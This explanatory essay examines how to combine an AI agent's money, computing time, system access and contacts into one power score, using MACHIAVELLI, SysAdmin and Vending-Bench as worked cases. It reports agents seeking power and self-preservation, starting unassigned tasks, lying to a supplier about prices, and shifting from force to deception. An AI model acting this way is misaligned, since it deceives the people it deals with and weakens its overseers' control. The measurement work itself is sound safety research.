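# Combining an AI Agent's Money, Compute, Access and Contacts into One Power Score

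## What a single power score is for, and why the units matter

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to send emails, run code or order goods. In 2026, it usually has a large language model at its core. Whoever deploys an agent decides what money, computing time, access to computer systems and organisations, and contacts with people it may have. A power score is a single number meant to express how much an agent could do with all of these combined. Someone who wants to limit an agent's power might want such a number, but it is difficult to produce because dollars, hours of computing, permissions and people have no common unit.

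The wish to limit an agent's power comes from the argument, made in Carlsmith (2021), *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, that power helps with almost any objective, so a capable planning system with a flawed objective will tend to seek power unless something stops it. One of Carlsmith's examples is an AI in charge of an electricity grid. If a flawed objective leads it to supply only one of two towns during a storm, the harm may be serious but is contained. If the same system breaks into other computers for more processing power, it has begun to gain power, which Carlsmith considers much more dangerous. Carlsmith presents the link between flawed objectives and power-seeking as an empirical hypothesis, and allows that training might break it.

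### The four resources in a working agent

An agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that sells books, candles and prints. According to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026), the safety startup Andon Labs rented the premises for three years and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and an internet connection. The lab told Luna to open a shop and run it at a profit. Luna picked the stock, set prices and opening hours, commissioned a muralist and hired staff. It works through email, a phone line, security cameras and the card. It found its staff much as a human manager would. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes job postings on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist, and interviews over Google Meet with the camera off.

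Money is the most general of the four resources because it can buy nearly everything else. It buys goods, computing and human labour, including, as Carlsmith points out, the labour of people willing to do illegal things. How much it achieves still depends on who holds it. Andon Labs asked Luna only to make a profit, and by August 2026 Luna had made sales but no profit.

Computing time lets an agent run faster, run many copies of itself or train new systems. A mild version of this is already common. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in Andon Labs' shops and cafés, a lead agent directs sub-agents that handle procurement, customer messages and logistics. Each extra agent uses more computing time. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's personal agents have their own cloud computers.

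Access means permission to read, change or run things in a computer system or an organisation. Without access, or a person who acts on its output, a model affects nothing outside itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that two identical models can carry quite different risks if one sits in an isolated test environment and the other can call tools. The kind of permission also matters, because an agent that can only read a database cannot directly alter it. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists debugging a computer system among the jobs for dots, and that generally requires more than read access.

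An agent's contacts are the people or other agents it can reach who may act on what it says. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives small, everyday examples, in which a dot starts a refund request with a shop once its user approves, helps rearrange volunteers' shifts, and looks for leads for a small business. Carlsmith considers larger-scale uses, such as lobbying, steering political debate, or getting people to work for an AI through promises, persuasion or threats.

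A count of contacts doesn't measure how much power each contact gives an agent, which depends heavily on the arrangement around that contact. One of Luna's workers came late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. Staff at the lab then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs is the formal employer and guarantees the pay, so a worker on Luna's list of contacts gives Luna less power than the same worker would give an ordinary boss.

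### Uses that need a number, and uses that do not

The most demanding use of a power score is as a penalty. Suppose a designer wants an AI to do its task well while gaining little power. The designer can write the objective as

task reward − λ × power score,

where λ (lambda) sets how much reward one point of power costs. Subtraction needs a number on both sides, so a list of four amounts will not do. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) has an objective of this general kind with the sign reversed. It starts from human power, understood as people's capability to attain a wide variety of goals, combines individual measures of it into an aggregate, and has the AI softly maximise that aggregate. Whether the power in question is the AI's or humanity's, the objective needs one figure.

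Ranking agents also requires a single score, or at least an order. An operator with a thousand agents and enough auditors for fifty has to decide which fifty to audit first. The third use is an overall budget, where the operator sets one limit on total power and lets each agent fill it with whatever mix of resources suits its work.

Limiting an agent's power doesn't require a single score or a common unit, because a limit can be a list of separate terms. Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claudius, an agent that preceded Luna, in charge of a vending machine in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom. PYMNTS reports that Claudius started with $1,000 and could place single orders of up to $80. Nobody had to decide how many dollars equal one contact to set those terms. Separate limits extend this approach by capping each resource, with no exchange between them.

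Evaluators can also measure each item separately, up to a point. *SysAdmin* (2026), a benchmark in which a model acts as an autonomous system administrator, defines the minimum resources and permissions that a task requires and then measures how far the model exceeds them. An evaluator can flag a surplus permission without deciding how much processor time it is worth, but needs weights to judge whether a model that took extra permissions overreached more than one that took extra machines.

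Penalties and caps also lead to different behaviour. If λ = 0.01, a step that adds 10,000 points to an agent's power score reduces its reward by 100 units. Net reward still rises if the step improves the task result by 150 units, and a larger improvement could offset a larger gain in power. A cap applies however much the task result would improve. But it gives an agent no reason to hold less power than it allows, while a penalty discourages even small acquisitions that the task does not need.

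### Two invented agents

The running example uses the two invented agents below. An agent's bundle is the list of amounts it holds. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor, the type of chip that most AI models run on.

| Resource | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $40,000 | $5,000 |
| Computing time | 500 GPU-hours | 4,000 GPU-hours |
| Access | 1 business system | 3 business systems |
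| Contacts | 100 | 2,000 |

Two bundles can be compared without weights when one dominates the other, meaning it has at least as much of every resource and more of some. If Agent A had B's computing time, access and contacts as well as its own $40,000, it would dominate B, and any sensible score would rank it higher. But A has more money and B has more of everything else, so neither dominates.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) compares power using a relation similar to dominance. It treats an agent as more powerful when the agent can bring about a wider range of lotteries, where a lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. In one version, situation 1 gives at least as much power as situation 2 if, after some relabelling of the outcomes, every lottery attainable in situation 2 is also attainable in situation 1. The relabelling keeps the amount of power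 from depending on which particular outcomes are in reach. Like dominance, this relation leaves some pairs unranked. For example, if one situation offers only one guaranteed outcome and another offers only a coin toss between two outcomes, no relabelling makes the lottery in either situation attainable in the other. The paper also warns that inferring power from generic resources is an idealisation, since more money or computing may not help with every goal.

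To rank A against B, a score needs something that dominance does not supply. The crudest method is to add the raw figures. A gets 40,000 + 500 + 1 + 100 = 40,601 and B gets 5,000 + 4,000 + 3 + 2,000 = 11,003, so A looks almost four times as powerful. If the money is counted in thousands of dollars instead, the agents' holdings stay the same but the ranking reverses. A gets 40 + 500 + 1 + 100 = 641 and B gets 5 + 4,000 + 3 + 2,000 = 6,008, which puts B ahead by more than nine to one.

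It does not take a change as large as a thousand to cause the reversal. Any money unit above about $6.48 is enough.

| Units used in the sum | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars, GPU-hours | 40,601 | 11,003 |
| Tens of dollars, GPU-hours | 4,601 | 6,503 |
| Thousands of dollars, GPU-hours | 641 | 6,008 |
| Dollars, GPU-minutes | 70,101 | 247,003 |

### Weights and tradeoff rates

The raw sum looks as if it had no weights. In fact it gives every resource a weight of one, where a weight is the factor by which a score multiplies an amount before adding it to the others. Written out in full, a weighted sum is

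score = w₁ × dollars + w₂ × GPU-hours + w₃ × systems + w₄ × contacts.

Each weight has its own unit, such as points per dollar or points per contact. Switching from dollars to thousands of dollars leaves the score unchanged if the money weight is also multiplied by a thousand. The reversal happened because the units changed but the weights stayed at one.

Dividing one weight by another gives a tradeoff rate, the amount of one resource that the score treats as equal to one unit of another. For example, one GPU-hour counts as much as w₂/w₁ dollars. Four resources make six pairs, so every weighted sum with positive weights contains six tradeoff rates, although any three that link all four resources determine the other three. Under the first raw sum, one dollar, one GPU-hour, one contact and an entire business system all count equally. Under the version in thousands, one contact counts as much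 as $1,000, as does the business system. Probably no one would defend either set of rates if they had to write it down.

A leads by $35,000, and B leads by 3,500 GPU-hours, 2 systems and 1,900 contacts. B scores higher exactly when its three leads together count for more than $35,000. If systems and contacts count for nothing, the break-even rate is $10 per GPU-hour. If a GPU-hour counts as $2 (a figure picked only for the arithmetic), B's extra computing is worth $7,000, and the systems and contacts have to make up the other $28,000. That takes a little under $15 per contact if systems count for nothing, or $14,000 per system if contacts count for nothing. In the first case, people who disagree about which agent is more powerful can argue instead about whether reaching one more person is worth $15.

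If one bundle of resources has at least as much of everything as another, and more of at least one resource, it scores higher under any positive weights. When each bundle has more of some resource than the other, either can score higher, depending on the weights. Leaving a resource such as contacts out of the score is also a choice of weights, because it gives that resource a weight of zero.

A weighted sum also gives each unit of a resource the same value no matter how much the agent already has, so the two-thousandth contact adds as much as the first. It can't represent complements, which are resources that can do more together than the sum of what each can do alone. Access to a payroll system and a contact who approves payments might be an example. Sienicki and Sienicki write "capability + autonomy + access" in one of their schemes, but they explain that the plus signs mean a combination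 of properties, not numerical addition.

### What the figures can bear

Even well-chosen weights work only with amounts that we can meaningfully multiply and add. Money qualifies because it lies on a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so we can say that A has eight times as much money as B. GPU-hours also qualify, provided the chips are alike.

Access is harder to score. Permissions have a natural order: changing files is more than reading them, and full administration is more than changing them. An ordinal scale records only that order, so any increasing numbers can label the levels. If the labels are 1, 2 and 3, an agent that can read one system and administer another scores 4, the same as an agent that can change files in two. With the labels 1, 10 and 100, the first agent scores 101 and the second 20. With 1, 5 and 6, the first scores 7 and the second 10. All three labellings respect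 the order, but no single weight converts one into another, as it could with dollars and thousands of dollars. Counting systems instead, as the running example does, produces a ratio scale, but it measures the number of systems rather than the power they give. Three shared calendars do not give three times the power of one payroll system. Contacts have the same problem.

Different uses of the score require different kinds of scale. A ranking needs only an ordinal score. A penalty needs a score whose differences are meaningful, because the agent weighs each increase in power against a gain in reward. A budget shared by several agents needs a ratio scale, because the operator adds their scores and compares the total with a ceiling. Sienicki and Sienicki provide none of these scales. They list capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence as factors in what an AI could do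 on its own, but they write the result as an unspecified function of the five and assign no weights. They say that neither AI capability nor human control over it has an agreed scalar measure, so subtracting one from the other would first require fixed definitions in common units.

There are three main proposals for weighting the resources in a single score. Market pricing weights each resource by what it costs to buy. Convertibility weights it by how far, how fast and at what loss an agent can turn it into other resources. Worst-case use weights it by the most harm an agent could do with it. Some designers instead try to remove the units by normalising each resource, then add the results without weights, as the MACHIAVELLI benchmark did for characters in text games.

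## An unweighted total: power in the MACHIAVELLI text games

MACHIAVELLI, published by Pan and colleagues in 2023, is a benchmark of 134 text-based games that measures how much harm AI agents do and how much power they gain while trying to win. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes in total. In each scene the player picks from a list of actions, and annotations record the game points, harm (such as lying, stealing and killing) and power that go with each choice. The benchmark's power score is the unweighted sum of four kinds of power.

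In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) used the benchmark to test a way of steering trained agents away from harmful or power-seeking choices. They chose ten of the benchmark's 30 test games, including *Undercover Agent*, *Battlemage* and *A Midsummer Night's Choice*, to best cover the behaviours they wanted to study. They report each kind of power as well as the total, so readers can check how well the total reflects its parts.

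### Adding watts to money

The formula is

power(π) = (1/k) × Σ (E_watts + E_money + E_well-being + E_influence),

where π is the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) and the sum runs over k playthroughs. Each E adds up one kind of power over all the scenes of a playthrough. Watts stand for physical energy, money for economic power, well-being for influence on how other characters fare, and social influence for effects on the social status of the agent or others.

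Nobody knows a rate for converting watts into money, let alone into other people's well-being. The unweighted total still counts one unit of each as equal, much as some national power indices weight their parts equally. A sum of unlike things can have a clear meaning if someone has measured their effects on the same outcome. Welsch's *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices* gives the example of phosphorus and nitrogen, which both over-fertilise water. A kiloton of nitrogen has about a tenth of the effect of a kiloton of phosphorus, so ten kilotons of nitrogen can stand for one of phosphorus. Nobody has measured a shared effect like this for the four kinds of power in the games.

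The formula also adds over time. Annotators answered questions about the physical, economic and social impact of the character's actions in each scene, so the total reflects influence used over a whole story, while a bundle lists what an agent holds at one moment. An agent can therefore get a higher total just by playing through more scenes.

### The random player as a yardstick

Mujtaba and colleagues report every power score relative to a player that picks actions at random. They set this player's average over 1,000 playthroughs to 100. A score of 150 for money means the agent got one and a half times as much money as the random player did on average, whether the game counts in dollars or gold coins.

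Dividing each component by the random player's amount removes the units, but it also weights the component by one over that amount. If random play rarely brings in money, each extra coin adds a lot to the total. The weights then depend on how often the games' writers let random choices earn money, which has little to do with how much money matters.

The choice of typical agent can also change which of the two agents in the running example ranks higher. Suppose the typical agent has $10,000, 1,000 GPU-hours, 2 systems and 500 contacts. Dividing each holding by the typical amount and adding the results gives Agent A 4 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 5.2 and Agent B 0.5 + 4 + 1.5 + 4 = 10. Changing the units would not affect these totals. But if the typical agent has only $1,000, A gets 41.2 and B gets 14.5, which reverses the ranking.

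The order of division and addition also matters, because dividing only the total leaves each kind of power weighted by its original units. If a random player collects 10 units of physical power and 40 of money, and an agent collects 20 and 40, normalising first gives the agent 200% and 100%, which average 150%. Adding first gives 60 against 50, or 120%. If money is counted in units ten times as large, the first method still gives 150%, but the second gives 24 against 14, or 171%.

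The formula adds raw scores, and the published figures suggest that Mujtaba and colleagues normalised afterwards. For one of their agents, the language model Llama 2 7B instructed to play morally, the four normalised components average 96.3 but the normalised total is 99.35, so the total can't be a plain average of the four.

### Steering against one component at a time

The main agent in the study learned each game by reinforcement learning, with game points as its only reward. Mujtaba and colleagues then trained a classifier for each kind of harm and power, which estimates from the text whether an action involves it. To steer the agent, they mixed two sets of probabilities for each action a:

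π(a) = (1 − α) × P_trained(a) + α × P_classifier(a).

At α = 0 the trained agent plays as before. At α = 1 the classifier alone determines the agent's actions, so as to avoid one attribute, such as social influence. Another agent, the oracle, avoids the attribute using the benchmark's true labels instead of a classifier's predictions.

| Agent | Physical | Money | Well-being | Social influence | Total |
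|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random player | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 173 | 151 | 164 | 167 | 164 |
| Trained with a harm penalty | 109 | 113 | 104 | 102 | 106 |
| Steered by classifier (α = 1) | 89 | 92 | 90 | 58 | 87.9 ± 2.0 |
| Steered by true labels | 56 | 39 | 64 | 31 | 89.4 ± 11.6 |

The harm penalty in the third row comes from Pan and colleagues. During training, it lowers the value of any action whose predicted harm or power-seeking passes a threshold. It removed most of the excess power, and the agent still earned 27.7% of the available points, compared with 29.7% without the penalty. The agents steered at α = 1 earned 11.9%, about the same as the random player.

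Social influence fell to 58 under steering while the total stayed near 88, and with true labels it fell to 31 while the total stayed near 89. The figures in the last two rows describe different agents, so they don't show whether agents substituted money or force for lost influence. The 58 is for the agent steered against social influence. The 87.9 is the mean total of separate agents, each steered against a different component, and Mujtaba and colleagues don't give the individual totals.

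Simple arithmetic explains much of the gap. At α = 1 the trained agent no longer influences which actions are chosen, so the untargeted components are probably near the random player's 100. If each component makes up a quarter of the total, cutting social influence to 58 lowers the total to about 90 without any substitution. The same calculation gives 97 or 98 for each of the agents steered against the other three components, and the four totals average 95.5. The reported average is lower, so if the shares are equal, the untargeted components must on average have fallen too, whereas substitution would have raised them.

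For the agents with true labels, the calculation gives an average of 86.8, slightly below the reported 89.4. The gap may mean that some untargeted components rose, but it is small compared with a standard deviation of 11.6.

But equal shares are an assumption. If the sum used raw scores, one component with large numbers could make up most of it. Social influence might then be 2% of the total, and cutting it to 31 would lower the total by less than 2 points. Distinguishing this from substitution would require all four components for each steered agent and the random player's raw amounts, neither of which the study includes.

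The study does show signs of another kind of substitution. Agents that sought less power and did less killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more. Mujtaba and colleagues think this reflects how the games are written, since scenes often offer lying as the milder alternative to killing. The power total doesn't include deception, so an agent that switches from force to lies can lower its power score while getting much the same result.

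The scores behind all of these averages vary widely between games. Across the ten games, the reward-trained agent averages 173 for physical power, with a standard deviation of 193, and 151 for money, with a standard deviation of 144. The fall in money under steering was not statistically significant. The gap between 173 and 151 is weak evidence of a real difference, as is a gap of a few points between totals.

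### Multiplying instead of adding

Adding is not the only way to combine four amounts. Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give the same ranking whatever units the data come in. Their answer for ratio-scale quantities with no common unit, as Welsch restates it, is that only a product will do:

score = money^a × computing^b × systems^c × contacts^d,

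where the exponents take the place of weights. The result assumes that all amounts are above zero, that more of a resource never lowers the ranking, and that the ranking has no sudden jumps.

With a product, the ranking of agents doesn't depend on the units. Counting money in thousands of dollars divides every agent's score by 1,000^a, where a is the exponent on money, so the order stays the same. Only a product has this property. Taking logarithms turns a change of units into a shift by a constant, and a ranking that stays the same under every such shift must trade the logarithms off at the same rate everywhere. The ranking must therefore come from a weighted sum of logarithms, which is the logarithm of a product.

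*Indikatoren der Umweltqualität* (Ebert and Welsch, 2003) ranks two polluted bodies of water by sum and by product. Changing the units reverses the ranking by sum, as it did for Agents A and B, but not the ranking by product.

A product also solves the yardstick problem, because dividing each resource by a baseline amount changes every score by the same factor. For benchmarks of processor speed, *How not to lie with statistics* warns that arithmetic means of normalised results lead to mistaken conclusions. It recommends the geometric mean, which is calculated by multiplying the results and taking a root.

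With all exponents equal to one, Agent A scores 40,000 × 500 × 1 × 100 = 2 billion and Agent B scores 5,000 × 4,000 × 3 × 2,000 = 120 billion, so B wins by a factor of 60 in any units. A has eight times as much money as B, while B's product of the other three resources is 8 × 3 × 20 = 480 times A's. If the exponent on money is raised to 3, A's advantage in money becomes 8³ = 512 and A wins narrowly, so the ranking still depends on the exponents someone chooses.

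The exponents set a tradeoff between percentages. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the ratio of two weights in such an index gives the percentage rise in one indicator that makes up for a one per cent fall in another. If money has an exponent of 3 and contacts an exponent of 1, gaining about 3% more contacts makes up for losing 1% of the money. The dollar value of a GPU-hour therefore depends on what the agent already has. With equal exponents, one more GPU-hour counts as much as $80 for Agent A and $1.25 for Agent B. It is hard to see why the same hour should be worth 64 times as much to Agent A.

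If resources are multiplied together, a zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero. *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026) points out that in an arithmetic mean, a surplus in one dimension can fully offset a deficit in another. A score of zero would be reasonable for an agent with neither access nor contacts, which has no way to affect anything, but it is badly wrong for an agent with no money that can administer a payroll system and write to 2,000 people.

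Designers often replace zeros with a small number. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI models, sets a minimum of one billionth for its normalised values before taking logarithms. If the amounts aren't normalised, replacing zeros can make the ranking depend on the units again. Suppose B loses all its money and the designer replaces the zero with 1. If money is in dollars, A scores 2 billion and B scores 24 million. If money is in thousands of dollars, A's score falls to 2 million while B's stays at 24 million, so B ranks higher.

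Ebert and Welsch's result also doesn't cover things that can only be put in order, such as read, write and administrator permissions. Temperatures have more structure than that, but Welsch shows that any ranking that combines them with pollutant loads and stays the same when their scales change must ignore one of the two. Ebert and Welsch's result also applies only to rankings, not to the size of the scores. A product and its logarithm rank all agents identically, but they grow at very different rates, so using them as penalties would give an AI different incentives.

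### Five kinds of power-seeking, judged separately

*SysAdmin*, published in July 2026, avoids some of these problems by measuring each kind of power-seeking separately. It gave seven models a total of 2,800 system administration tasks. Five AI judges read the logs, each looking for one kind of behaviour: self-preservation, increasing autonomy, acquiring resources, modifying the environment or concealing actions. A separate combined judge gave an overall verdict, so that a hidden backdoor, for example, would not count twice. The table shows the percentage of tasks flagged by the judges, before corrections, for four of the models, with the sum of the five rates added for comparison.

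| Model | Self-preservation | Autonomy | Resources | Environment | Concealment | Sum of five | Combined judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 | 0 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 0.1 | 7.4 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

All five rates have the same unit, but the way of combining them still changes the models' ranking. GPT-5 mini is the second worst of these four models by the sum but the best by the combined judge. Double counting can't explain the whole difference, because the combined judge flagged fewer of GPT-5 mini's tasks than the resource judge did alone. The counts are small, since each model did 400 tasks and 0.8% of those is about three. People who checked the combined judge's 51 flags rejected 11, and the corrected overall rates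 range from 0 to about 5.6%.

An operator can learn more about what to do from the separate rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had been told it would be terminated if its pass rate fell below a certain level. It scored on self-preservation because, when the rate fell below that level, it went back to fix earlier tasks and openly gave this reason. Gemini 2.5 Pro often started tasks that nobody had assigned to it yet, which *SysAdmin* attributes partly to hallucination. Clearer limits on each task might help with Gemini, while removing the threat of termination might help more with Claude. Even the separate categories can be too broad, since acquiring resources covers both diverting processor time and taking money. An operator who wanted to cap each of these would have to split the category again.

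## Market prices: Vending-Bench and the net worth of an agent

A market-price score is the total dollar value of everything an agent holds, much like the net worth of a business. Andon Labs, the company behind Luna's shop, has scored AI agents this way since 2025. Its benchmark, Vending-Bench, has a language model run a simulated vending machine.

### An AI that runs a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives each model $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a vending machine. The agent finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email and sets prices. A second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. The run ends if the main agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

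Vending-Bench uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, a normal level of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. If a drink normally sells 10 cans a day at $2 and its elasticity is −1.5, a 10% higher price cuts sales by 15%, to 8.5 cans. The simulation then adjusts sales for factors such as the weekday and the weather.

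The first version scored an agent by its net worth at the end:

net worth = cash in hand + cash in the machine + unsold stock at its wholesale purchase price.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at the time, averaged $2,217.93 over five runs. A person who tried the task for five hours finished with $844.05.

Sonnet's best run shows a problem with counting stock toward net worth. When the machine ran low, the model ordered new products instead of using those already in storage, so unsold goods piled up. Only one of the ten runs by the two leading models ended with more than $500 in cash, and it was not Sonnet's best run.

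Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* scores an agent only on its bank balance after a simulated year, and the agent's instructions include this rule. The starting cash and the fee are unchanged, and the fee totals $730 over the year, so an agent that sells nothing goes bankrupt. Suppliers may now overcharge or go out of business, and customers may demand refunds.

The change in scoring greatly affects how much leftover goods count. In one run, Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each. If unsold, they would add $117 to the score in the first version and nothing in the second. At an invented retail price of $3 a can, they could sell for $180. Even in a simulated shop, the designers had to choose how to value unsold stock.

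Balances are much higher than in 2025. According to the Chinese news outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), published in mid-November, Gemini 4 Carbon finished the simulated year with $16,484. GPT-6 Astra, the leader in September, finished with $15,515, and Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth with $9,628. Andon Labs reports a margin of ±$1,074 for Astra's average, so Gemini's lead of about $970 may be due to chance.

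Market prices suit Vending-Bench because the goal is money and the agent can sell all of its stock. A can of cola is useful to the agent only for the dollars it will bring in, so nobody has to decide how to weigh cola against money.

Computing costs can go on the same scale. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the fees for running a model through one simulated year at $810 for Astra and $104 for GPT-6 Sol, which earned $14,428. Subtracting the fees would cut Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381. Combining a score with its cost generally requires an opinion on how much each is worth, as the evaluation group METR points out in a note, but in Vending-Bench both are already in dollars.

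But a bank balance is a poor measure of what an agent could do. Every model starts with $500, so a market-price score would rank them equal on the first day, yet a year later Gemini 4 Carbon had $16,484 and Grok 4.3 had $35. The final balance reflects skill, but *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark with a similar setting, notes that final outcomes alone reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

Fable 5.2, for example, identified its task as a test and had read the paper about it. It treated suppliers and complaints as possible traps, placed only small orders, and paid about 40% more for the same goods. 新智元 reports that Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. The balance therefore partly reflects Fable's caution rather than its ability.

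### Pricing Agents A and B

Besides money, computing time is the only resource in the running example with an open market. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, with access and contacts counted as zero, Agent A is worth $40,000 + 500 × $2 = $41,000 and Agent B is worth $5,000 + 4,000 × $2 = $13,000. B matches A only if each of its two extra systems is worth $14,000, the same break-even figure as before.

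Real prices vary widely. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 per hour for the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, and cites a market median near $3.39. Narahari writes for Akash, which offers GPUs for rent, but IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) also shows a wide spread, from $1.49 at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft's Azure. It lists a rate of $5.97 for prepaid blocks at Amazon's AWS.

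| Price per GPU-hour | Agent A | Agent B | Value per extra system at which B draws level |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.49 (Vast.ai) | $40,745 | $10,960 | $14,893 |
| $2.00 (illustrative) | $41,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 |
| $3.39 (median) | $41,695 | $18,560 | $11,568 |
| $5.97 (AWS, prepaid) | $42,985 | $28,880 | $7,053 |
| $12.29 (most expensive) | $46,145 | $54,160 | B is already ahead |

At the median price, A still leads by $23,135. If the extra systems are valued at zero, each of B's 1,900 extra contacts must be worth a little over $12 for B to catch up.

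Most single-GPU rates are between $2 and $7, below the $10 at which B moves ahead on computing alone. A would therefore normally rank higher, but a scorer who used the most expensive seller's rate for the same chip would rank B higher.

A price index makes it harder to pick a seller whose price favors a particular result. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that takes a weighted mean of rental prices from large clouds, smaller providers and marketplaces, together with surveys of contract prices. Someone still has to choose the sources and their weights, but the people who do so are not also deciding which AI agent should rank higher.

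### Why use prices at all

The main advantage of market prices is that anyone can check them. An operator who wants B to score low can choose a cheap quote for computing, but only from the range of real quotes, whereas a weight the operator made up would have no such limit. Prices also update without a committee's decision.

Using market prices also removes one way of gaming the score. Suppose a score values a GPU-hour at $1 when the market price is $2. An agent can then lower its score by $1,000 by spending $2,000 on 1,000 GPU-hours, and it loses nothing if it can resell them for $2 each. If the score valued each GPU-hour at $2, the purchase would leave the score unchanged.

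This works only if the agent can buy and sell at about the same price. Replacing B's 4,000 prepaid hours at the median price would cost $13,560, which gives B a score of $18,560. But prepaid hours may be impossible to resell, and if they are, B's score at resale value is $5,000. This gap between buying and selling prices is also a formal problem for scores built on conversion. Neither score measures what B could do by running the chips.

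Market prices also reflect what a good is worth to marginal buyers, who would stop buying if the price rose slightly. Someone willing to pay $50 for a GPU-hour pays only about $3.39 if that is the going rate. Another 500 hours may give an agent far more power than their price suggests if they let it finish training a system it could not otherwise use, but they may add almost none for an agent with nothing useful to run.

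### When the price of computing halves

An agent's market-price score can also change while the agent stays the same. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. That increase would have raised B's score by $2,600 even if B had gained no GPU-hours.

Relative prices change too. The investor Tunguz says the hourly price gap between two other Nvidia chips, the B200 and the H200, fell to $0.28 in late 2025 and later widened to $1.80. Although the chips themselves had not changed, an agent with 4,000 hours on the B200 would have scored $1,120 more than one with 4,000 hours on the H200 at the first gap and $7,200 more at the second.

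If the price of a GPU-hour drops from $2 to $1, A's score falls from $41,000 to $40,500. B's score falls 31%, from $13,000 to $9,000, even though B can still run the same programs for just as long.

Both scores go down even though both agents can now get more computing time. B's $5,000 used to buy 2,500 extra GPU-hours and now buys 5,000. A's $40,000 used to buy 20,000 and now buys 40,000.

This matters most when the score serves as a limit. If the operator caps B's score at $13,000, B can't add any computing at the old price. At the new price, the same cap allows B to keep its $5,000 and hold 8,000 GPU-hours, twice as many as before.

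There is a case for letting the score fall when computing gets cheaper. If power means an advantage over others, an hour of computing may give less of it when everyone can afford more. In a price war between two vending agents, for instance, cheaper computing might help both and leave neither ahead. But a task that takes 4,000 GPU-hours takes that many at any price, and any damage it does may not depend on what rivals own.

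A designer could freeze prices at a fixed date, as economists do when they measure a country's output in constant prices. The score would then stop moving with the market, but it would go out of date. The choice of date would also affect the score, because the contract price of computing was almost 40% higher in March 2026 than in October 2025.

Shortages cause a different error, because the quoted price can understate the value of computing time an agent already has. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand GPUs of every type had sold out in early 2026, and that customers were keeping the ones they had despite higher prices. In such a market, A's $40,000 might buy no on-demand computing, while B could use its 4,000 hours at once.

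### Access, contacts and possible damage

Access and contacts are harder to price because much of their value depends on trust. An employer may let an agent read the payroll system for its job, but the agent can't legitimately sell that permission, and the employer can withdraw it at any time. The price of a software licence is also a poor guide to the value of access, since a licence to check payslips may cost the same as one to approve payments.

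Advertising prices show the cost of reaching people, not of getting them to act. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tests agents with real businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models ran five businesses each, and that every business started with $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, email and the ability to create sub-agents. GPT-6.2 Astra spent $65 per business on advertising and made no sales.

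Astra still came first, because its businesses lost only $89 on average. Claude Fable 5.2's five businesses made 11 sales in total but lost an average of $203. So the agent that achieved the least in the market ranked first by money. The test was short, and some of the spending might have paid off later, but an agent can keep a high net worth simply by doing very little.

Vending-Bench 2 also shows that a contact can be valuable without having a price. Andon Labs reports that in one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 per soda but told a new supplier it was paying $1.00, and the supplier matched the false price. The lie would save $35 on an order of 100 sodas. The score doesn't include the value of the email account or the supplier's trust, and it doesn't subtract the supplier's loss.

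Some kinds of access and contacts are traded on illegal markets, such as fake accounts and stolen logins. But the price of a fake account probably depends mostly on how hard it is to get past a platform's checks, even though the same account could be used to post a fake restaurant review or to impersonate a public official.

If every login could do 20 times as much damage as it cost, prices would still work as weights, because a score based on them would rank logins correctly. When the ratio of damage to price varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that a login to a shop's network and a login to a hospital's network each sell for $1,000. Misuse of the first could do $20,000 of damage, and misuse of the second could do $2 million. The ratios are 20 and 2,000, but a score based on market prices treats the two logins as equal.

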